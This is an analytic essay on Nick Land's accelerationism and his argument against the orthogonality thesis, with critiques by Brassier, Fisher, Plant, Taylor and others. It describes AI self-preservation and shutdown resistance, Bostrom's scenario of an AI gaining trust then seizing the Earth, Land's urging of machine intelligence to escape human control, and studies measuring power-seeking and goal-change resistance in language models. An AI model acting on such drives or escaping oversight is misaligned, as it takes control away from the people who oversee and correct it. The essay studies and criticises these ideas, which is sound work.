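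Land accepts this description but doesn't share the complaint. He calls this twisted kind of purpose, which emerges from the loop itself, "teleoplexy". He treats it as a matter of degree and describes it as "indistinguishable from intelligence". That description goes too far, for the reason already given about the economy as a whole. The port's managers have goals, but the loop between cranes and ships mostly produces effects without having goals of its own.

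The essay is stronger on prices, because they let an event that may never happen affect where money goes today. Imagine a company with no profits and a 10% chance of being worth $1 trillion in ten years. If investors want their money to double over those ten years, the company is worth $50 billion now. If a new forecast raises the chance to 20%, the company is worth $100 billion, and it can raise $10 billion instead of $5 billion by selling a tenth of its shares. It can spend the extra $5 billion on engineers and machines, although only the estimate has changed. Land writes that values which exist only as estimates acquire "a power of command" over the economy.

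This is ordinary finance and is correct. But the estimate comes from information people have today, and markets price many incompatible futures at once. Shares in a coal mine and a solar company can both be expensive at the same time. Land then imagines a price system that learns to value its own growth and moves capital into machines that improve themselves. He presents this as a hypothesis that research might refute, which is more cautious than anything in "Machinic Desire".

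### Prediction without time travel

Some people who work on AI safety have rebuilt Land's idea using the concept of an agent, which is something that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses between them on that basis. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, has written that "agency is time travel", because the consequence of an action helps explain why the agent took it.

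The future can seem to act on the present without any information travelling backwards, because people act on forecasts. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella in the morning because meteorologists, using earlier measurements, have forecast rain for the afternoon. It's natural to say that she took it because of the rain, but she would have taken it even if the afternoon had stayed dry.

Better predictors see further ahead, so their present behaviour depends more closely on what will happen. They also tend to gain money and influence, which lets them act on more of their predictions. On this account, capitalism can look like an invasion from the future because it is full of people and firms that earn money by predicting events. Some versions of the argument extend it to a machine that seeks only power, which requires further premises about intelligence and goals.

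The reconstruction explains how the prospect of AI can help to produce AI without requiring the future to act on the present. It also removes the suggestion that the outcome already exists. Agents respond to the future they predict, but they can predict wrongly or want a different future. O'Sullivan reports that Alex Williams, who thought the process Land relied on had stalled, wanted the left to use hyperstition to bring about a future after capitalism. If the same mechanism can help bring about either his future or Land's, it isn't evidence that either will happen.

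The internet boom of the 1990s, the source of Land's own example, shows how widely a wrong forecast can spread. Telecoms executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. The mathematicians Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, or growing about eightfold in three years. The faster rate had been roughly right for a brief period in 1995 and 1996.

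Companies borrowed heavily and laid fibre-optic cable for the traffic they had been told to expect. Most of the cable sat unused, and WorldCom, whose executives had promoted the claim, went bankrupt in 2002 amid an accounting scandal. The internet kept growing, though more slowly than claimed, and other firms later bought much of the cable for a fraction of what it cost to lay.

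## Why the 1990s writers welcomed human obsolescence

"Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," Land wrote in "Meltdown". This is a forecast, which doesn't in itself show that he welcomed the outcome. It is also ambiguous, because "human" can mean the species or the idea, roughly, that each person is a separate self with a fixed nature and a right to be in charge. If only the idea disappears, people live on but think of themselves differently. Land uses both senses. He compares living things to the clay that DNA left behind, which seems to imply that people won't survive. But he also describes selves dissolving into networks and bodies joined to machines, which people might survive.

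### The human security system

The human security system stands in the way of either outcome. "Machinic Desire" divides it into pods, short for politically organised defensive systems. The state is a large pod that passes authority down through the family to the individual self. Land models all pods on the ancient Greek city and gives the largest a single law, that "the outside must pass by way of the inside". A customs post works in a similar way, letting travellers bring in almost anything as long as an official has a category for it.

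The self is on the list because of Freud, who pictured a simple organism as a blob of sensitive matter with a protective outer layer. The organism tries to keep stimulation low, and when hunger disturbs it from within, it acts until calm returns. This is negative feedback, and Land calls Freud's organism "a little security system". On this view, people slow capital down just by trying to stay as they are. An employer who keeps an ageing clerk out of loyalty slows capital a little, and so does the clerk who goes home at six. "Meltdown" says of capital that "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag".

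In this line, Land rewrites Nietzsche, whose prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd that man is something to be overcome and asks what they have done to overcome him. In Land's version, capital does the overcoming and humans are the obstacle.

Land predicts that the security system will let AI in only as property, a slave bound by built-in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. "Turing cops", the police who restrain intelligent machines in Gibson's *Neuromancer*, will watch over it. He also counts schools as part of the security system. He says they exist to prevent learning, because real learning would hand control to the future.

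### Forecast, acceptance, enjoyment and advice

Suppose a hand-loom weaver in 1820 believes that power looms will replace him. He might accept this and look for other work, enjoy a novel about a town run by looms, or urge his neighbours to buy power looms. None of these responses follows from his forecast, and he could do any one without the others.

In "Circuitries", Land forecasts that "life is being phased-out into something new", and he accepts this in the same sentence, saying that only stupid people think they can stop it. He also clearly enjoys the prospect, since his style borrows from horror films and addresses the reader as a character on the run from the police. Alex Williams, in e-flux, quotes Land's phrase "impending human extinction becoming accessible as a dance-floor", and explains that underground dance music, drugs and theory let individuals feel an inhuman speed they could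 not otherwise experience. Williams calls this an enjoyable alienation. It was enjoyable partly because it was temporary.

In "Machinic Desire", Land states that revolution must move away from socialist regulation and towards "ever more uninhibited marketization" of the processes breaking society down. Tuomas finds similar advice in another 1993 essay, "Making it with Death", where Land tells readers to look for the places where capital is least human and least under control. Land also describes revolution there as a surrender rather than a duty. He therefore recommends freeing markets and giving in, which he expects to end in human obsolescence, but he doesn't recommend killing anyone.

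Readers often confuse acquiescing in human extinction with striving towards it. Le (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?*, a comparison of Land and Brassier, writes that Land encourages people to acquiesce in their extinction, and a few lines later that extinction is all the more reason to strive towards the machines that will cause it. The texts support acquiescence better than striving. Plant and Land are milder still in "Cyberpositive", where they mostly ask readers to see a crisis as the arrival of a new order, an attitude of acceptance with some enjoyment.

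### The human as a restriction

Land's main reason for welcoming the end of the human can be restated as an argument:

1. What people call "the human" is a set of limits that philosophy, the family and the state have placed on thought and desire.
2. Capital and machine intelligence break these limits.
3. Breaking a limit releases whatever it held back.
4. So the end of the human is a release, and people should welcome it.

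The philosopher Land blames most is Immanuel Kant, who argued that people never know things as they are in themselves, only as the human mind arranges them. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), a set of notes on Brassier's criticism of Land, gives the example of a table. Someone who can build tables and knows every use for them still knows them only as they appear to people. Kant meant this as a modest admission about the limits of knowledge, but Land saw it as another way of controlling what gets in, since nothing can enter experience until the mind has found a category for it.

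In his 1988 essay "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest", Land connected this to apartheid. South African employers needed Black workers, but the state forced those workers to keep their homes and families elsewhere. He thought capitalism as a whole treated the poor countries it relied on the same way, using outsiders without letting them change it. At the time he wanted a violent feminist revolution against this arrangement, because he thought women had no stake in it. By 1993 he was looking to capital, rather than women, to overthrow it. Le, in the essay QOSHE reprinted, thinks Land had the same motive throughout, which was to attack people's habit of treating themselves as the centre of reality.

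The 1988 essay is evidence against the view, sometimes taken by critics, that Land's later move to the far right proves what he had meant all along. Verso's *On Nick Land* also warns against reading anyone's early work as if it already contained their later positions.

Land took the rest of the first premise from two French sources. Georges Bataille, the subject of Land's only book from those years, thought that people come closest to reality when they lose themselves, as in sacrifice or erotic ecstasy. Deleuze and Guattari held that desire doesn't originally belong to anyone, and that social machinery produces the individual who seems to own it.

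The first premise is partly true. Philosophers and governments have often defined the human in ways that excluded people, and the Greek city in Land's model kept slaves. An e-flux essay on race and accelerationism has as an epigraph Kodwo Eshun's remark that most African-Americans seem to "owe nothing to the status of the human". But most campaigners against slavery wanted to extend that status to more people. The medallion that Josiah Wedgwood made for them in 1787 shows a man in chains under the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" A history of exclusion is a reason to change who counts as human, but giving up the category altogether needs a further argument.

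The third premise fails because removing a boundary doesn't always free what is inside it. Skin separates a person's inside from the outside, but removing it doesn't free him the way opening a cell frees a prisoner. Land would reject this distinction between skin and a cell. In "Machinic Desire" he calls the skin of Freud's organism "political or policed", and he says that the self doesn't own its skin but migrates across it. He then has to explain what is released when the person is gone. In these essays his answer is impersonal desire, but he later argued instead that intelligence serves itself.

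Le finds a second argument in Land's work, about knowledge. Human needs distort how people see reality, and we can think about things only as they relate to us. The distortion therefore ends only when human thinking ends, at death. A machine that replaced us might think without our self-regard. Even before it arrives, we can learn from the prospect of extinction that reality doesn't depend on our thinking about it.

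The last point is sound, but anyone can learn it from astronomy. Le explains that Brassier does roughly this by basing his own philosophy on the eventual death of the solar system, which will happen regardless of who controls the economy. If extinction is meant to cure human self-importance, people only need to think about it, not hasten it. The rest of the argument is weaker. Death removes the distortion only by ending perception altogether. A machine would also perceive the world through its own sensors and categories, so its view might be better than ours but would still depend on its own perspective.

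### Plant's women and machines

Sadie Plant published *Zeros + Ones*, a history of computing centred on women, in 1997, the year she left Warwick. In it she looks forward to the end of men's control over women and machines rather than the end of people.

Plant's heroine is Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Babbage had borrowed its punched cards from the Jacquard loom, and Lovelace wrote that the engine would weave algebraic patterns as the loom weaves flowers and leaves. Freud had suggested that weaving might be the one technique women invented. Plant replies that if he was right, women invented the ancestor of the computer. She then follows women through the jobs that connected machines to one another and to offices, as telephone operators, typists and the human "computers" who did calculations by hand.

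The title refers to binary code. Plant wants to overturn an old symbolism in which one stands for man and zero for woman, who is seen as lacking something. But a computer needs both digits. The binary number 101 is five, and without its zero it becomes 11, which is three.

Plant argued that men have treated both women and machines as tools for someone else's purposes. As tools become complex and connected, they begin to do things their owners didn't plan. Women have long worked alongside these machines, and have had to be adaptable because they weren't allowed to be in charge. So as machines escape control, in her view, women escape with them, and the men who thought they were using both lose out. Plant called this cyberfeminism, and elsewhere described it as an uprising by the goods and materials of the patriarchal world.

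Land used a similar image in "Meltdown", where AI arrives as a "feminized alien grasped as property". He uses woman mainly as a metaphor for the machine, whereas Plant writes about actual weavers and typists, who survive the change she describes. She predicts that one model of the human will become obsolete, that of a man who stands apart from his tools and commands them. She clearly welcomes this but gives little advice, because she thinks it is happening without a plan.

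Her history is good evidence that men have treated women and machines as tools, but it doesn't show that women and machines will escape together. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, cleaned cotton far faster than people could by hand, but it left the people treated as tools worse off by helping planters extend slavery across the American South. Typewriters and telephones did bring many women paid work, so the effect depends on who owns the machine and what work it leaves for others. The sociologist Judy Wajcman made a related objection in *TechnoFeminism* (2004), arguing that if digital technology frees women by its nature, feminists have no political work left to do.

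Plant's argument does not fit what happened in computing itself. In the United States, women's share of bachelor's degrees in computer science fell from about 37% in 1985 to about 18% in 2011, while computers spread to nearly every office and home.

### Resistance as domination

Even someone who dislikes where capital is going might hesitate to stop it, because stopping it takes power. "Meltdown" treats both fascism and social democracy as reactions against commerce, and accuses the left of siding with "self, family, community, nation" against everything foreign to them. The implied argument is that only a strong authority could hold capital back, and that such an authority would have to police trade, movement and research, so anyone who resists capital is asking for more domination.

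This is a fair warning about some kinds of resistance, but Land wrongly treats all restrictions alike. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and created inspectors to enforce the rule. The inspectors' use of state power left the children less dominated. Domination also doesn't stop when the state withdraws. In "Meltdown", employers end up capturing even a worker's slightest adjustments for profit.

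Land also denies that anyone can judge the process from outside. He writes that anyone who condemns an infection assumes they are insulated from it, so the only test left is how well it spreads. He quotes an opponent, the science-fiction critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, who objected that this kind of writing robs future generations of their place in human history and of what parents and teachers would have passed on to them. Land answers "It's war," which isn't an argument. A doctor with influenza can still tell that influenza is bad for her, and by Land's test the best germ would be the one that spreads most successfully.

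In another e-flux epigraph, Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian also present a choice between defending an inherited image of the human against capital and accepting that the means of production are making their own revolution. This choice leaves out anyone who wants the machines without that image or without their present owners, which is close to what Plant wanted and what a left-wing accelerationist manifesto demanded in 2013.

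### Brassier on willing the end of the will

Brassier had been close to Land at Warwick and edited *Fanged Noumena* with Mackay, so he criticised the work as an admirer. He made the criticism at a symposium at Goldsmiths, University of London, on 14 September 2010, where Noys and Fisher also spoke. Xenogothic calls the symposium the first public event to discuss accelerationism.

Land says an unconscious process drives people and that they cannot grasp it from within, yet he also tells them to intensify it. Brassier asks, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Xenogothic compares people in Land's account to a car whose pedal something else is pressing, so they can't decide to accelerate. If the process runs to its end, nobody will be left to carry it further or to enjoy it.

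Part of this objection is easy to answer, because people can choose a future in which they can no longer choose. Patients do this when they agree to a general anaesthetic, and parents do it when they plan for the years after their death. But the patient wants to wake up healthy, and the parents want their children to do well. Each can name someone who benefits, while Land, in his 1990s essays, cannot name anyone who would benefit from human obsolescence.

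Land's advice to free the markets is also pointless if capital will escape whatever people do. If capital needs their help, people are more than a drag on it, and they can ask why they should help. Land hints at a reply at the end of "Circuitries", where he imagines a guerrilla sent back from the future in a human disguise so complete that it includes the guerrilla's own mind. On this view, his essays are part of capital's escape, like a virus that carries instructions for copying itself. That would explain why he wrote them, but it gives readers no reason to agree.

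In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Nick Land replies that the process is itself the critique and that the only way forward is further in. A critic can accept the first claim and still reject the second. Capitalism does destroy old beliefs about human nature, but people can learn from this and try to change course.

### Noys and Fisher

In *Malign Velocities*, Noys argues that the pleasure accelerationists take in speed is a symptom of how unpleasant work is under capitalism. A worker who can't escape a machine may find it easier to bear by imagining that he wants it. Noys traces this pleasure from the Italian Futurists to Land, and keeps finding the same wish to merge with the machine that wears the worker out. One example is Lyotard, who claimed in 1974 that English factory workers had enjoyed the destruction of their bodies in the mills.

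Noys also charges that the theory repeats a capitalist fantasy, described by Marx in the third volume of *Capital*, in which money grows without labour. Someone who puts £100 in a bank at 5% has £105 a year later, and the bank statement shows only money turning into more money. But the £5 came from a borrower whose employees had to produce something and sell it. Land's account of self-expanding technocapital seems to leave out labour in much the same way.

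This was a strong criticism of essays written in the 1990s, when every large firm depended on its workers. It gets weaker if machines take over the work, because the bank statement would be closer to the truth. The other charge would remain, because workers would have no reason to celebrate becoming unnecessary.

Fisher made his criticism as an insider. k-punk's *Accelerationism full blurb* (2010) lists him as a founder member of the CCRU, and at the symposium he still compared Land to Nietzsche. By then he had also taught in a further-education college, which he described in *Capitalist Realism* (2009). The markets that Land had expected to dissolve every authority had produced targets, audits and self-assessment forms, a result Fisher called "market Stalinism". He saw a similar failure in culture, where music and films mostly recycled earlier decades.

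He told the symposium that capital can never set aside its human face. Companies need brands, families to sell to, and managers who believe in what they are doing. He added that near-monopolies such as Microsoft dominate real capitalism and slow innovation to suit their business. Land could answer that the monopolies and the forms are the human security system at work, since he held that critics had only ever attacked an early, immature capitalism. That answer can't be tested against the present, and neither can his claim that capital's human features are a symptom of underdevelopment.

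Fisher doubted that the people who denounce consumer society would give up what it offers, and he never defended life before capitalism. He still thought the left had to want a future of its own, but he objected to waiting for capital to supply it.

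## Land's argument that intelligence must serve itself

In his 1990s essays, Land could not name anyone who would benefit from human obsolescence. In the 2010s, on his blog Xenosystems, he named intelligence as the beneficiary. In his view, intelligence can have no lasting purpose except to become more intelligent. If he is right, a machine that escapes human control will not waste its powers on something trivial, and anyone who values thinking has a reason to want it to escape.

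Land developed this view in opposition to the orthogonality thesis, a claim that underlies much of the worry about AI.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach goals, and a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as north is to east. You can't tell what an agent wants from how intelligent it is, just as you can't tell how far east a town is from how far north it is.

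The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand chemistry, finance and human feelings better than any person, and use that knowledge to turn the Earth into paperclips. It would also have instrumental goals, which help with nearly any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources and creativity as goals of this kind. For instance, a paperclip maximiser would resist being switched off because it couldn't make paperclips while off.

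The words "in principle" matter. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about AI for sliding from the claim that such a machine is possible to the claim that it is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, also separates two versions of the orthogonality thesis, which Jessica Taylor quotes in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). His weak version is only that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. His strong version is that giving an agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it.

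### How means become ends

In "Against Orthogonality", Land accepts Omohundro's list of drives, which comes from the AI safety writers he is arguing with, but denies that an intelligence can want anything else. He says these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence is biological: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth.

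The taste for sugar is an example. Our ancestors needed energy, and those who enjoyed sweet fruit ate more of it and left more children. People now enjoy sweetness for its own sake, even in a diet drink that contains almost no energy.

This is a plausible account of where final values come from, but the diet drink is a problem for Land's conclusion. The drinker's taste no longer serves the need that produced it and is now a purpose of its own. Overgrowth has also produced very different results, including the peacock's tail, parental love and a passion for chess. If means can become so many different ends, the history of life looks more like evidence for orthogonality than against it.

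In his 2017 blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack grants that Land may be right about nature. But he thinks Land cannot know that there are no purposes beyond nature. He adds that if there are none, people are free to choose their own goals. Pollack might choose the health and happiness of human societies. This second reply doesn't depend on religion, and I think it is the better one.

Land's 2013 post "Monkey Business" applies the same idea to the economy. Michael Anissimov, a fellow member of the anti-democratic movement called neoreaction, had written that the economy should serve something beyond itself. Land answered that modern economies have already reversed means and ends, a reversal he also described a year later in "Teleoplexy".

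The monkeys in the title are people, and their business is the competition for sex and status that evolutionary psychologists describe. Land says capitalism disguises itself as a better way to compete. For example, a man buys a sports car to impress his neighbours, and the manufacturer uses the profit to buy robots. Land calls the wish to put human ends first again a defence of stupidity.

Means often become ends, in business and elsewhere, but Land's argument requires that no intelligent agent can resist this tendency. A university may start by raising money in order to teach, and later choose what to teach by how much money it brings in. Many people do resist, however, retiring when they have enough money and spending what they saved. Growth can also become an end without intelligence becoming one, as when a port attracts more ships to pay for its cranes but gets no cleverer.

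### Why a clever machine might drop its goal

In the post "Stupid Monsters", Land tries to supply the missing reason why intelligence must serve itself. He argues that an advanced intelligence works on itself as well as on the world. A machine that redesigns its own thinking will sooner or later examine its goals, and a superintelligence that did so would surely notice that making paperclips is a foolish purpose. He points out that makers regularly fail to set lasting goals for what they make. For example, evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but they invented contraception, and the Israelites soon broke the law Moses gave them.

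Yudkowsky also uses the example of evolution as evidence that people will struggle to give an AI the goals they intend. The example supports him at least as well as it supports Land. People who use contraception have escaped evolution's purpose without making intelligence their new purpose. They spend the time they gain on careers, friends, football and the children they do have.

It is also unclear what standard the machine would use to find its goal silly. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers whether to start caring about mathematics instead. It can judge the change only by whether it would lead to more paperclips, and it would not. People do sometimes give up a goal after reflection, but usually because it conflicts with something else they care about. A man might stop collecting stamps because he wants to see more of his family. Such a conflict can't arise in a machine with only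 one goal.

Land sometimes writes as if intelligence needed encouragement to serve itself. In "Pythia Unbound" he discusses Bostrom's scenario in which people build an AI to answer questions and reward it by pressing a button. The AI wins their trust, then takes over the Earth so that it can press the button forever and protect it from every threat. Land urges this machine to forget the button, improve its own mind and turn the solar system into computing machinery, but it would not need this advice if intelligence served itself by nature.

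### Two pills for Gandhi

Land makes his most careful argument in "Will-to-Think", which starts from a thought experiment well known among AI safety researchers. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he opposes killing and can predict that he would kill if he took it.

The case shows that an agent can have a reason to protect its goals without any special attachment to its own character. Gandhi refuses the pill because he cares about the people he would kill. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it love mathematics because it would then make fewer paperclips.

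Land thinks this example is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do to him. He proposes a second pill that would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence and might also change his values, in ways Gandhi can't foresee without taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. He reduces the choice to one question, "Is there anything we trust above intelligence", and claims that anyone who answers yes contradicts themselves.

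A rough calculation, which is not Land's, shows what Gandhi might consider. Suppose he expects to prevent 100 deaths in the rest of his life. With the pill he could prevent 1,000 if he still cared about peace, but he would cause 1,000 if he came to favour war. If p is the probability that he still cares, the expected number of deaths prevented is

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,000.

This is more than 100 only if p is above 0.55. If the worst outcome is that he loses interest in politics and takes up geometry, he should take the pill whenever p is above 0.1. The second pill is tempting, as Land says, because intelligence helps with almost everything Gandhi wants, but he can still have a good reason to refuse it.

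Land would object that the calculation judges the pill by Gandhi's present values, which a wiser Gandhi might see were mistaken. This objection is serious, since if Gandhi learned that a boycott he supported was causing a famine, he would change his mind and be glad that he had. But a head injury can also change what a person cares about, without giving them any insight. The second pill could work in either way, and Gandhi can't tell which from its description.

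Gandhi also has more choices than Land allows. One reader of the essay pointed out that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out which changes of values would be improvements. He could also take a tenth of the pill and see what happens.

### Can anyone argue against thinking?

Land replies that all such caution already relies on thought. People who ask whether to trust intelligence are using it to find out, and those who refuse to think about the question have no argument to offer. Land concludes that only those who favour thinking can think through their own position without undermining it.

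A person can use reasoning without valuing it above everything else, even though nobody can argue against all reasoning without using it. A customer can, after all, use her phone to cancel her phone contract. People also use their judgement to limit their later judgement. A man who knows that he talks himself into driving home after a few drinks may sensibly give his car keys to a friend before the party. Likewise, Gandhi can trust his own judgement about the pill without trusting whatever mind the pill would give him.

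Land called the endpoint of this argument Pythia, after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. In his posts, Pythia is an intelligence that seeks to increase itself. He writes, "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia. Thus, what we really want, is Pythia."

The second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Intelligence can be useful for many goals without being the goal itself. A doctor who wants to cure cancer may need a more intelligent machine, but her goal is still the cure. Land could answer that means tend to turn into ends, so the doctor or her machine will eventually value intelligence for its own sake. This reply returns to the argument of "Against Orthogonality", where the evidence showed only that means sometimes become ends.

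### Whether selection would settle it

Land also has a practical answer, which is to ask which side will win. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, develops a better version of this argument. It concedes that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, and that intelligence won't make a machine kind, but argues that such a machine would lose to its competitors. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep relating its knowledge back to paperclips, and it would have to resist improvements that threatened its goal. A rival whose only goal was to become more capable would have neither problem.

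How much this matters depends on whether guarding a goal always takes up part of the machine's effort. If it does, the paperclip maximiser might grow by 9% a year while its rival grows by 10%. The rival's size relative to the maximiser's would then increase about 2.5-fold in 100 years and more than 9,000-fold in 1,000. But if the maximiser only has to store a definition of a paperclip and postpone production until it has no rivals left, it can also grow by 10%, and their relative sizes stay the same. The essay replies that a goal must survive many changes in how the machine understands the world, which may take much more effort than storage. That is possible, but nobody has measured how much effort it takes.

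The strongest objection, according to the essay, is that a machine with a stupid goal might win early, growing so fast that it eliminates every competitor before selection has time to work. The essay argues that even a sole ruler would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own copies. This is true, but a paperclip maximiser would use intelligence for all those things and still aim only to make paperclips.

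One reader pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being clever. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The reply is fair, but it limits the argument to contests that intelligence decides.

### Yudkowsky's aliens and Taylor's third position

Yudkowsky's main defence of orthogonality is a thought experiment in which aliens offer us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We could easily work out how to make a great many, so a mind can work out which plan would produce the most paperclips. A machine that always carried out that plan, without being paid, would be a paperclip maximiser. Land never shows in his posts what would prevent such a machine from existing. But the example only establishes the weak version of the thesis, because it doesn't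 address which machines people are likely to build.

Taylor once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and she takes Land more seriously than most of her former colleagues do. She thinks he refutes a loose version of orthogonality common in conversation, in which people already know what they value and thinking only helps them get it. A rabbit has no opinion about how to arrange the stars, and most people have none about whether a perfect computer copy of a person would be that person. People can form values about such things only by thinking. But she does not think Land refutes the technical version, because she sees no good reason a machine with a fixed goal should be impossible in theory. She is less sure anyone could build one in practice.

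Taylor also rejects Bostrom's picture, partly because she thinks intelligence changes the form preferences take. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay £1 to exchange any drink for one he prefers. He can start with tea, make three exchanges and end up with tea again, £3 poorer. A more intelligent agent would notice this and make its preferences consistent, so muddled preferences should be rare in very clever agents and almost unavoidable in very simple ones. This is a good objection to the image of two independent axes, but it doesn't answer the main worry, because wanting paperclips above all else is consistent.

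Her argument about changing concepts goes further. A goal has to refer to something, and a mind that learns more may stop believing that thing exists. Suppose someone who has devoted his life to pleasing the spirits of his ancestors stops believing in spirits. He will have to decide whether to look after his ancestors' graves, their living descendants or neither, and he can't work out the answer from his old goal. A paperclip maximiser with a complete theory of physics might have similar trouble deciding what counts as a paperclip.

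Taylor also doubts that beliefs and values can be cleanly separated. Suppose one homeowner thinks there is a 2% chance of a flood that would cost her £100,000, and another thinks there is a 1% chance of a flood that would cost her £200,000. Both expect to lose £2,000, so both will pay the same for insurance, and an observer can't tell from the purchase alone who fears floods more and who merely expects them more. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's bribe, odd beliefs about aliens make people behave as if they had an odd goal. Since intelligence changes beliefs, Taylor infers that it probably changes whatever we call values too. She admits that this argument is weaker than the one about consistency.

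Taylor answers Land with a mathematical model called logical induction, in which a reasoner with limited computing power uses a kind of betting market to estimate whether mathematical statements are true. Two such reasoners could think forever, each becoming more consistent, and still settle on different probabilities for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. If values work the same way, as she suspects, greater intelligence will change them without making every mind converge on a single point such as Pythia.

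Taylor calls her position the obliqueness thesis because it lies between Bostrom's right angle and Land's diagonal, on which goals and intelligence move together. Her very rough guess is that the truth is only 3 degrees from Land's view, though she says it is unclear exactly what she is measuring. Even a small angle could matter a great deal. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that as long as superintelligent machines could end up with different values, only some of which we could accept, it matters as much as ever which kind people build. That puts Taylor much closer to Yudkowsky than to Land on what to do.

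### What current models seem to want

Researchers have begun to test whether capable AI systems have similar preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and had the models choose one from each pair. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Circular preferences, like those of the man with the drinks, were rarer in larger models and fell below 1% in the largest, as Taylor's argument about consistency would predict.

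Larger models also had more similar preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same data. If so, the similarity gives Land little support, since a model trained on very different material could be just as capable and have different preferences. The study also measured the models' stated choices, which may differ from what they do.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026) gave ten models computer tasks in which breaking an instruction would serve an instrumental goal such as self-preservation. The models rarely did so in 1,680 trials. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, compared with about 20% for any two models if all ten had been equally inclined to do it. Three of the tasks produced 84.9% of the cases, so the behaviour depended heavily on the situation.

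In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated computer system for 2,800 tasks. After correcting for scoring errors, they estimated that the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% across the models. When they told models to seek power, their method detected it every time, so the low rates are probably not due to the method missing cases.

If Omohundro's drives were the only real purposes an intelligence could have, one would expect to see more of them than this. Land could reply that his argument is about minds that redesign themselves, which these models weren't doing. That is a reasonable defence, but it means there is not yet evidence for his claim. Azarm and Wei also found that the models resisted having their goals changed more than they sought power, which looks more like Gandhi refusing the first pill than taking the second.

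### Whether Pythia would be good

Even if Land is right that every sufficiently advanced intelligence ends up pursuing more intelligence, that is no reason to welcome the outcome, as with the hand-loom weaver. Land correctly says that the likely result for humans is no argument against his claim. Yudkowsky also separates prediction from endorsement, presenting orthogonality as a description of which minds are possible and saying that it implies nothing in favour of paperclips.

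Many organisations come to put their own survival ahead of the purpose they were founded for. A charity set up to end a disease may keep raising money after the disease has gone. Even if every charity did this, it wouldn't follow that the founders had wanted a permanent fundraising office, or that the world was better for having one.

Land needs a reason to think that intelligence is good for its own sake, and not only for what it can discover, cure or enjoy. In the post "Intelligence and the Good" he argues that, from the standpoint of increasing intelligence, more of it is better than less. That is true, but it doesn't show that intelligence is good for its own sake, since more paperclips are likewise better than fewer from the standpoint of a paperclip maximiser.

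## Later accelerationists and who they say will benefit

Land thought intelligence itself would benefit. Most later accelerationists kept his view that technology and markets drive each other, but hoped for different beneficiaries. The political theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted working people to gain. Some of the technologists who started effective accelerationism in 2022 hoped for human abundance, and others for the spread of intelligence through the universe. The investor Marc Andreessen promised that everyone would gain.

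### Left accelerationism

Srnicek and Williams set out their programme in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published by Critical Legal Thinking in 2013. They thought Land had described capitalism perceptively, but that capitalism now held technology back through patent wars and repeated versions of the same gadgets. They also argued that work had spread into the rest of life, although John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that the working day would fall to three hours.

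They wanted to keep capitalism's machinery and have it "repurposed towards common ends", with economic planners using the modelling and data analysis that companies already use. Their example was Project Cybersyn, a computer and telex network that Chile's socialist government built in the early 1970s to coordinate state-owned factories. It helped the government move goods during a truck owners' strike in 1972, but it never ran the country's economy, and the coup of 1973 ended it. The manifesto acknowledges that Cybersyn and similar Soviet experiments failed, and attributes their failure to the political and technical limits of the time.

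For the medium term, Srnicek and Williams wanted new institutions for developing economic ideas, popular control of the large media, and an alliance of people in insecure jobs. They expected these to strengthen one another in a feedback loop that would benefit the left.

The alliance fits badly with the wish to work less. Workers have usually won concessions by threatening to stop work. Automation weakens that threat, so they would need to control the machines before giving up their jobs. The manifesto also defines democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting. A government could claim to have reached that goal without holding elections, and people without jobs or votes would have little leverage against it.

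Franco Berardi, an Italian theorist whom *Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts with Srnicek and Williams, holds that acceleration only makes capital stronger. Land agreed in 2017 that it has this effect, but he welcomed it. He called Srnicek and Williams's distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". Capitalism grows by destroying its own firms and products, so he saw its destruction and its intensification as the same thing. In his view, anything that sustained acceleration would be capital, whoever owned it.

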